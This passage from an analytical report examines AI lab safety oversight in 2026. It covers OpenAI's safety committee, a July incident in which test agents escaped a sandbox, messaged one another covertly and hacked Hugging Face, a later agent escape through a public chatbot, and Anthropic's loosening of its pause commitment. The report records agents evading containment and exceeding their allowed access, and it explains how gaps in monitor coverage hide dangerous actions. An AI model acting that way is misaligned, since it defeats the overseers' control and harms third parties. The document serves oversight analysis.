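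Kolter's two formal requests rule out a board that never acts. The more useful comparison is with a weak committee that would delay one launch in 50, perhaps only when a problem is too obvious to ignore. The table shows how likely each committee is to delay exactly two launches, using rates that are all invented.

| Launches reviewed | Chance of two delays if the committee works (1 in 10) | Chance of two delays if it is weak (1 in 50) | Which the record favours |
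|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1.5% | Working, by about 13 to 1 |
| 20 | 29% | 5% | Working, by about 5 to 1 |
| 40 | 14% | 14% | Neither |
| 80 | 0.85% | 26% | Weak, by about 31 to 1 |

The same two delays can thus be good evidence for the committee or strong evidence against it. When Kolter testified, the committee had been independent for about 20 months. One review a month would make the record moderately encouraging, while two a month, or about 40 in total, would make it uninformative. Forty reviews is plausible because OpenAI's framework covers well-known releases, significant changes to existing models and some agents that only its own staff use, though the committee may not review all of these.

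Counting informal delays could change the result completely. If the committee reviewed 40 launches and four information requests counted as delays alongside the two formal ones, the ratio would rise from even to more than 800 to one in favour of the working committee. A ratio that large mostly shows that the model no longer works. Even a weak committee will ask for a report that staff forgot to attach, so this kind of delay probably affects far more than one launch in 50, whether or not the committee is any good.

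### Why the count can mislead

A good review may cause very few delays. Engineers who expect hard questions from Kolter will try to fix problems before he sees them, so the review can make a model safer even if the committee approves it without delay. If OpenAI's teams were so careful that even a strict committee would delay only one launch in 50, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no delays in 20 launches, so a run like that would be hardly any evidence against the committee. Counting delays also wouldn't help anyone tell a strict committee from a weak one, since both would delay launches at about the same rate.

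Delays can also happen for reasons unrelated to risk. A launch might slip by a day because two directors were travelling. A product team that is short of computing power or still fixing bugs might welcome a committee request for more data. It would help outsiders discount such cases if they knew how long each delay lasted, the stated reason, and whether OpenAI had already announced a launch date. Missing a public date is embarrassing, so few companies would do it just to make a committee appear active.

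A company that knows outsiders count delays can stage them. It could give the committee a launch date two weeks earlier than the one it intends to meet, let the committee ask for two more weeks, and then report the delay as proof of the committee's independence. The delays Kolter described are less likely to have been staged, since they happened before his testimony made the number public. Future delays will be weaker evidence unless OpenAI also releases records from before the decision, such as its product team's target launch date.

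### A changed launch compared with a late one

The number of launches the committee delays doesn't measure how much it reduces risk. If it holds a model back for two weeks and OpenAI then releases the same model with the same safeguards, the delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time, for example to run another test or to let software companies repair flaws that the model could exploit. Requiring OpenAI to remove a model's ability to act on the internet without supervision would probably make the public safer, even if the launch went ahead on time.

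Under the agreements with the attorneys general, a halt is the most extreme measure the committee can require, so counting delays leaves out most of what it is allowed to do. Customers can also test some changes, such as stronger refusals, but nobody outside can easily check whether a two-week pause was used well.

A delay can be worthwhile even if the launch then goes ahead unchanged. The committee may have asked for a test that could have revealed a serious fault, and the model may have passed. The test mattered only if a bad result would have changed the launch, which OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o was meant to ensure. Engineers could also stage a change by holding back a planned safeguard so that the committee can demand it. But this would take more effort than adjusting a date, and the engineers would have to keep it secret.

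The most informative record would list the version and safeguards OpenAI submitted, what the committee asked for, and what OpenAI released. OpenAI could withhold details that would help attackers and still say, for instance, that the committee had required tighter access to one function. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. That is the right kind of change, but the committee deserves credit for it only if OpenAI wouldn't have done it anyway.

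### Staff, overlapping boards and access to information

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help it oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee may not need its own researchers if it can have the company's staff investigate, but it would then be relying on the people whose work it is supposed to check, and a handful of directors can follow up on only so many answers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year, reports that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, although some of their work may continue elsewhere in the company.

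The California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements about what that means. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors could insist that the company provide some, though most of them are also directors of the company.

The critics' second complaint is about this overlap. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors are also on the company's board, and the exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that his appointment met the attorneys general's condition about six weeks before the deadline, but considers it the bare minimum. It also points to business ties. D'Angelo, one of the committee's first members, holds shares in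 Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

To address this conflict, a rule requires directors to consider only the mission when making safety decisions, whichever board they are acting for. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim objected that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. Regardless of the wording, directors still may not weigh stockholders' profits. But the mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, so a director who wants a quick launch can sincerely argue that a delay would deprive people of those benefits. A director influenced by money may be able to make the same argument without mentioning profit.

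Access to information may be the most serious problem. Kolter is entitled to attend the company's board meetings and to receive whatever safety information its directors receive, but this does not help him if executives keep something from the directors. The committee can also demand reports from leaders, but it has to know what to ask for. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty when Altman's account of what the earlier Deployment Safety Board had approved turned out to be inaccurate.

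Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in happened during testing, which is within the committee's remit but would not be covered by a count of delayed launches. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

California's November lawsuit names both the company and the nonprofit that the committee belongs to. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. These claims are unproven. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri,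 who replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. If OpenAI did break its internal policies, the committee either did not know or knew and failed to stop it.

Employees are the committee's best protection against an incomplete briefing, if they feel able to talk. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. They have an obvious grievance and present only one side of the dispute, but they also write that staff had until then been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, which suggests they are not purely hostile. The outside assessors who began working at OpenAI in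 November could become another source for the committee, particularly since their arrangement with OpenAI includes discussions with employees.

Christiano's appointment should add expertise, and he does not seem inclined to flatter his new colleagues. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and writes that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He says he is encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members take the danger. He also thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard the two delays do not yet meet.

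### The report on OpenAI's mission

OpenAI could answer some of these questions in the progress report that its California agreement requires it to publish at least once a year. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The agreement gives no exact date, so a short delay may not be a breach, but a company that wanted to show its oversight was working would have had good reason to publish on time.

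The agreement does not require the report to mention the committee. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in it when and how the committee delayed models or required safeguards, what it learned about security incidents, and how much money and staff it has, in figures that readers can compare from year to year. OpenAI could publish some of this without helping attackers or competitors. The number of launches the committee had reviewed by May 2026 would be enough to show which row of the table is most accurate.

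## OpenAI's agent breach and training pauses in 2026

OpenAI's review bodies mainly decide whether a model is ready to launch. But the company's most serious known failure of 2026 happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible was one it never planned to release. In July, AI agents left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

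The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the breach began in its own safety work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere.

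Most of this account comes from OpenAI, but the company had the security firm CrowdStrike check its findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour.

### Eight weeks of warnings

Staff had several chances to stop the agents before the break-in. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
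|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The activity went on for weeks. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. | On-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". |
| July 5 | Agents had crashed an internal service, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7. |
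| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19–20 | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs, connected the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |

The agents were back on the internet by July 8, one day after testing resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face's main systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI stopped the tests 55 days after the agents first gained unauthorised internet access on May 26.

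Hugging Face discovered the break-in. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public. That is correct, but OpenAI's own security tool raised the July 19 alert. Staff following it up found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. OpenAI would therefore probably have found out without the announcement, though about a week too late to prevent anything.

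The June 27 decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that resembles hacking, so the on-call staff may have taken the alert for a normal result. But the responders had also learned the most important fact, which was that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. Eight days later, the leaders handling that service's crash didn't know about the messages or understand why they mattered.

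This suggests that one sign of a substantive process is that warnings reach someone who can stop the work. A safety framework may name that person, but it also matters what happens by default when nobody is sure. In June, the default seems to have been to let the test run. In August, OpenAI reversed that default for its most severe alerts, so responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules matter because staff had restarted testing on July 7 without understanding what the agents had been doing.

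If OpenAI published how often responders had paused a run and how many of those pauses turned out to be unnecessary, outsiders could tell whether anyone follows this rule. Such a rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so a count with no unnecessary pauses would be suspicious.

### The runs that OpenAI did not monitor

OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not run it on the ExploitGym tests.

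Customers' versions of the models also had protections that the tests lacked. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Switching some protections off was reasonable, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. But a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff would not lower the model's score, so the need for accurate measurement doesn't explain why the monitors were missing.

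A monitor can catch nearly every dangerous action in the runs it covers and still miss most dangerous actions overall if many of them happen in other runs. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of a developer's runs and catches 95% of the dangerous actions in them. If half of all dangerous actions happen in the other 10% of runs, the monitor catches only 47.5% of the total. An outsider who knew only the 90% and 95% figures would greatly overestimate how much the monitor catches.

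Another indicator is therefore whether a safety process covers the developer's most dangerous activity, which may take place long before release. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Varying requirements by risk is a sensible use of limited effort, but July's gap came from this kind of judgement about which work was risky.

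OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitors for the review, so the result may be too favorable. The estimate also doesn't show that staff would have acted on the alert. They let the test continue after receiving one on June 27.

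### The first pause and the Astra decision

After OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, it began shutting down the models involved. By July 23 it believed it had stopped all work with the family of research models responsible and locked away their weights, the files that make up a trained model, but it found one more version on July 29. In its research systems, it also stopped its most advanced models from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

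The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

OpenAI was also becoming worried about Astra, which had no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

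On August 28, OpenAI restarted its largest training run under the new security requirements. It announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model on September 3.

In August OpenAI halted much of the work on Astra but let the parts that met its new security rules continue. This arguably went further than the framework's rule on halting development required, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI was writing the rules that determined which work could continue, because it had never written the Critical standard that its framework promised. Twenty-five days after its first public warning, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

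Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it needed them. Improvised safeguards can work, and Astra's test results were much better than its predecessor's. But without an earlier standard, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had accepted what it could achieve by September. Another indicator is therefore whether safeguards exist before a model reaches a threshold. By this measure, OpenAI did better on release than on development, since it was already running Astra when it discovered that its research systems needed stricter security.

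OpenAI may also have reached the Critical threshold earlier than it recognised. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the agents' behaviour might mean OpenAI had already passed its own red line. One definition of the Critical level is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. The agents in July had done something similar, though no one had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra its first Critical model. That may be defensible, because hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries and it is hard to know what one could have done alone. A Critical label would have made little difference to the model behind the breach, because OpenAI stopped training it on July 25. But an earlier label would have raised the question of whether OpenAI's other models of similar strength needed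 the same treatment.

### What stopping and monitoring cost

A company gives up something valuable when it stops training or uses computing power for monitoring, so either step is a fairly good sign that it takes a risk seriously. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, which adds a lot to the cost of those runs. The figure is relative to the monitored models' computing power, not OpenAI's total, and the company says it varies substantially between tasks.

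OpenAI also says the new security work has caused great cost and delays to its research, but it doesn't say how much. Part of the two-week pause may have been unavoidable, because engineers were rebuilding compromised systems in late July and some training could not have gone ahead safely whatever the framework required. The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence of a substantive safety process, because OpenAI kept that run waiting after the two-week pause ended while it set stricter requirements for the training environment.

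Astra's safeguards can also inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned that they could interrupt even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Annoyed users may switch to a competitor, which gives OpenAI a reason to loosen the safeguards later. Outsiders would notice this more easily than a change to the company's internal testing.

OpenAI also took a competitive risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believes its own guardrails prevent behaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios also pointed out that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". A partial pause can still be the right response if it covers the dangerous part. Outsiders can learn more from which runs OpenAI stopped than from whether it used the word "pause".

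### The second escape

On September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, another OpenAI agent got out of a test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was doing an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. This was the first such case OpenAI had reported since strengthening its controls in August.

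OpenAI admitted that the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions. In August it had described controls meant to stop a single compromised component from giving a model unauthorised internet access. Either the gap defeated those controls or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere. The second explanation is quite possible, because OpenAI had said in August that it was still putting some of them in place. If so, readers should not have treated the announcement as describing finished safeguards.

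OpenAI responded much faster than in the summer. *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from September 20 to October 1, so it began on the day of the escape. The pause was also broader, covering training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, while the earlier one covered some reinforcement learning. OpenAI stopped more work over one agent querying a chatbot than it had in early July over an administrator-level compromise of an internal service. It promised to restart only after checking that the gap was closed and then having testers attack the system again. In July, cyber testing had resumed two days after the company opened a security incident.

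This is the best evidence that OpenAI's escalation rules changed what the company does as well as its paperwork. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time. By late September, it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting American and Australian government websites, so almost any management would have been quicker to stop. The extent of September's problem is also uncertain. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

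OpenAI also decided in late September not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Withholding a finished model is expensive, so it is a better sign of a substantive safety process than publishing a new procedure. Outsiders would need to know which requirement the model missed, by how much, and whether the second pause would have delayed its launch anyway to judge how much better.

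### Safety cases and staged reviews

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases in training. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

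OpenAI's pause ended three days after the company proposed requiring safety documentation before training continues, so an obvious test is whether such a document existed for the runs that resumed. OpenAI does not appear to have published one, but it could have written one and kept it confidential. If so, the outside assessors who began working at the company in November could ask to see it. They could also ask whether anyone objected to a claim in it, and what happened next.

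The evidence for changes to the test environment is better. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes moving frontier training and evaluation offline and using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around that environment. The attacks revealed ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. A company that had only written a procedure would be unlikely to have such specific failures to report. The same day, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet at all during training, which is a physical safeguard in Rae and Provan's sense.

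In November OpenAI described its safeguards in three stages, covering research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. This addresses a weakness exposed by the July breach, that a review held only before launch comes too late if a model is already dangerous in the laboratory. However, OpenAI's model in the July breach was still at the research stage and had not reached the first of these reviews, so only the research safeguards would have helped.

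日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two of these safeguards. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The 35-second limit would not have helped on June 27, because staff decided that no order was necessary. The automatic stop is more valuable because, in at least one situation, it does not depend on staff deciding to act.

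OpenAI could show that it uses the staged reviews by publishing how many models reviewers sent back, at which stage and why. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that someone was applying a standard before release even in September. There is much less public evidence about the earlier step, when a model moves from research to use by staff. At that step the company has no launch date to miss, and customers wouldn't notice a delay.

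### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's process stopped valuable work. The company slowed Astra because of its own test results, held up its largest training run, then stopped its most capable models again in September and withheld a finished one. Even Not For Private Gain, which calls the breach foreseeable and avoidable, cites the Astra slowdown as a sign that the framework remained in effect.

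Critics can reply that OpenAI fixed its process only after the process failed. The company extended its monitoring to these tests after the breach, and it still had not updated its framework when it released a Critical model. Not For Private Gain argues that a framework is not serving its purpose if it is updated in response to a serious incident rather than before one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's response that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach and that it was tightening its standards as its models grew more capable. Both accounts can be true, but the gaps OpenAI closed in August were largely the ones the agents had just exposed.

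The revision alone does little to settle the argument, because an outsider should expect new rules after an accident whether a company's safety process is good or poor. The next warning, in September, is more informative because OpenAI's containment failed again but its staff stopped the work at once. That is a reason to think better of its escalation than of its containment, at least until outsiders have tested the offline environment.

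OpenAI had planned to update its framework before a model became Critical but did not, so the evidence about thresholds is weaker for OpenAI. It has another chance in biology and AI self-improvement, which have their own Critical thresholds. If it publishes the required safeguards there before a model reaches either threshold, it will be harder to argue that only a breach can make the company finish its plans.

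## Anthropic's promise to pause and its delays in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its written commitment by withdrawing a well-known promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its conduct nevertheless became more cautious that year, and in November it delayed its next model although, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong. By contrast, its competitor OpenAI stopped training in 2026 after its agents had escaped or a test result had alarmed it.

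### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) put its models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put them in place in time.

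The policy also set out how a pause would begin and end. Staff would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled, with tests meant to warn them well before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the test was too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would lock away the weights, and executives would consider deleting them.

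Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said in a footnote that other companies having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". The only reason it gave for substantially loosening the rules was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe.

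Anthropic advertised the pause in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. It called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy, which it said it was adopting unilaterally. But nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. When announcing the policy, Anthropic said its board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission.

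### The policy in use

Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky had joined the company full-time that January and later led the rewriting of the policy. The safeguards include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights.

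Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to trick without something very like the policy. Many departments had to help keep the classifiers running, and some of the people involved had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is defending his own project, but he describes in some detail how the policy worked. He also admits that he isn't sure the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting weights drew attention away from duller security work. His account is still good evidence that a written commitment led to a technical change.

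The change did not require a pause. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that no developer had yet paused for safety while others moved ahead, which implies that Anthropic had never paused its own training because of the promise.

Anthropic also loosened the policy several times. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Few companies would volunteer this if they only wanted to look safe. Anthropic then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o safety tests into a week, and that experience gives the argument some support.

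In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before it built models at the level below. In May, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from someone tricking the model than from one of the few employees capable of stealing it. Each change had a plausible reason, but each also made it easier for Anthropic to say it was following its policy.

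### What version 3 changed

The next revision was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or version 3.0, took effect on February 24. It lists the measures that would keep the industry's risks low but says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the old and new rules, drawing partly on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI.

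| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic holds back training or release until they catch up. | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits justify going ahead. It promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors. |
| If competitors are less careful | In 2023, that is no excuse outside an extreme emergency. From October 2024, a footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry. |
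| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic must have it once its models reach a higher level, though it never fully defines the standard. | Anthropic recommends it to the industry and sets itself research goals. |
| AI that can do AI research | Anthropic must show how it has dealt with the risks once a model can replace an entry-level researcher. | The threshold rises to a model that could double the speed of AI progress. Showing that the risks are under control is a recommendation. |

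Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it took on new duties. These include a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks, and a public list of safety goals that it grades itself on.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it alone has, or is about to have, a model that could double the speed of AI progress, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. It makes no such promise for a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation it considers likely enough to prepare for.

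Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. It argues that if the careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace, and Anthropic will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

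Karnofsky adds a practical reason. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years. He also thinks the prospect of a pause distorted the company's risk assessments, because staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would lead to one.

A strict threshold may tempt staff to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, because an unfavourable result has more serious consequences for the company. This makes strict thresholds a less reliable sign of a substantive process. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had become harder to interpret by February 10, 2026, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It said that ruling out a crossing was becoming more difficult and relied on more subjective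 judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold.

The timing looks bad, although Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, even though it could have avoided the report by declaring the model below the threshold.

### The charge that Anthropic moved the goalposts

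In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast like Odysseus. The critic argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Another commenter says people made career decisions because of the promise.

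Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's proposal allowed a company to carry on if others rushed ahead, provided it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

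Karnofsky may be describing his own intentions fairly, but Anthropic did change its standard on this point. Its first policy rejected competitors' models as an excuse, and the company drew a government's attention to the pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger Zvi, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made these commitments. The 2023 footnote had also anticipated competition, so it was not a new discovery in 2026.

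The best reply is that a company cannot keep such a promise if no competitor makes the same one. Williams and Freund consider two alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have left the promise in its policy and used the escape clause when a pause was due. The second would have tempted it to play down the risk its models added. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise openly was better, though they worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding any transparency.

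This is a good argument against making the promise, but a less persuasive defence of a company that had benefited for more than two years from the trust the promise earned. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In a LessWrong thread on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said he had never believed in the policy. A reader asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

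How binding a commitment is depends on the consequences of breaking it and on who can impose them. For Anthropic, the consequence was criticism. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is less ambitious than Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it is more binding because a court can enforce it.

### The delays of November 2026

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on November 30, proposed rules for the whole industry and announced several steps Anthropic was taking alone.

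Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they act as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

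Anthropic will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Its existing models remain available.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. The company calls this wait an experiment, intended to slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one.

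The training delay is close in substance to what the 2023 policy required. Anthropic decided that its security and alignment were not good enough for the next model, so it put off training. But version 3.0 does not seem to have required a delay, because Anthropic hardly has a clear lead. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

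The delay is at least consistent with the reasoning behind version 3. Anthropic had rejected a duty to pause regardless of what competitors did, and in April it added a sentence saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. A company may reasonably accept a six-week delay and still refuse to promise that it would accept a two-year one.

### How much time the delays buy

The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how these steps would affect the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or roughly 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland and his colleagues think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

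The 14-day wait sounds more modest but makes more difference because it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly took over AI research, the group expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

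Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of that minimum. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

By these estimates, the delays do little to slow AI down. As with the launches that OpenAI's committee delayed, the benefit depends more on how people use the time. If 100 staff worked on alignment for those six weeks, they would do more than 11 person-years of work.

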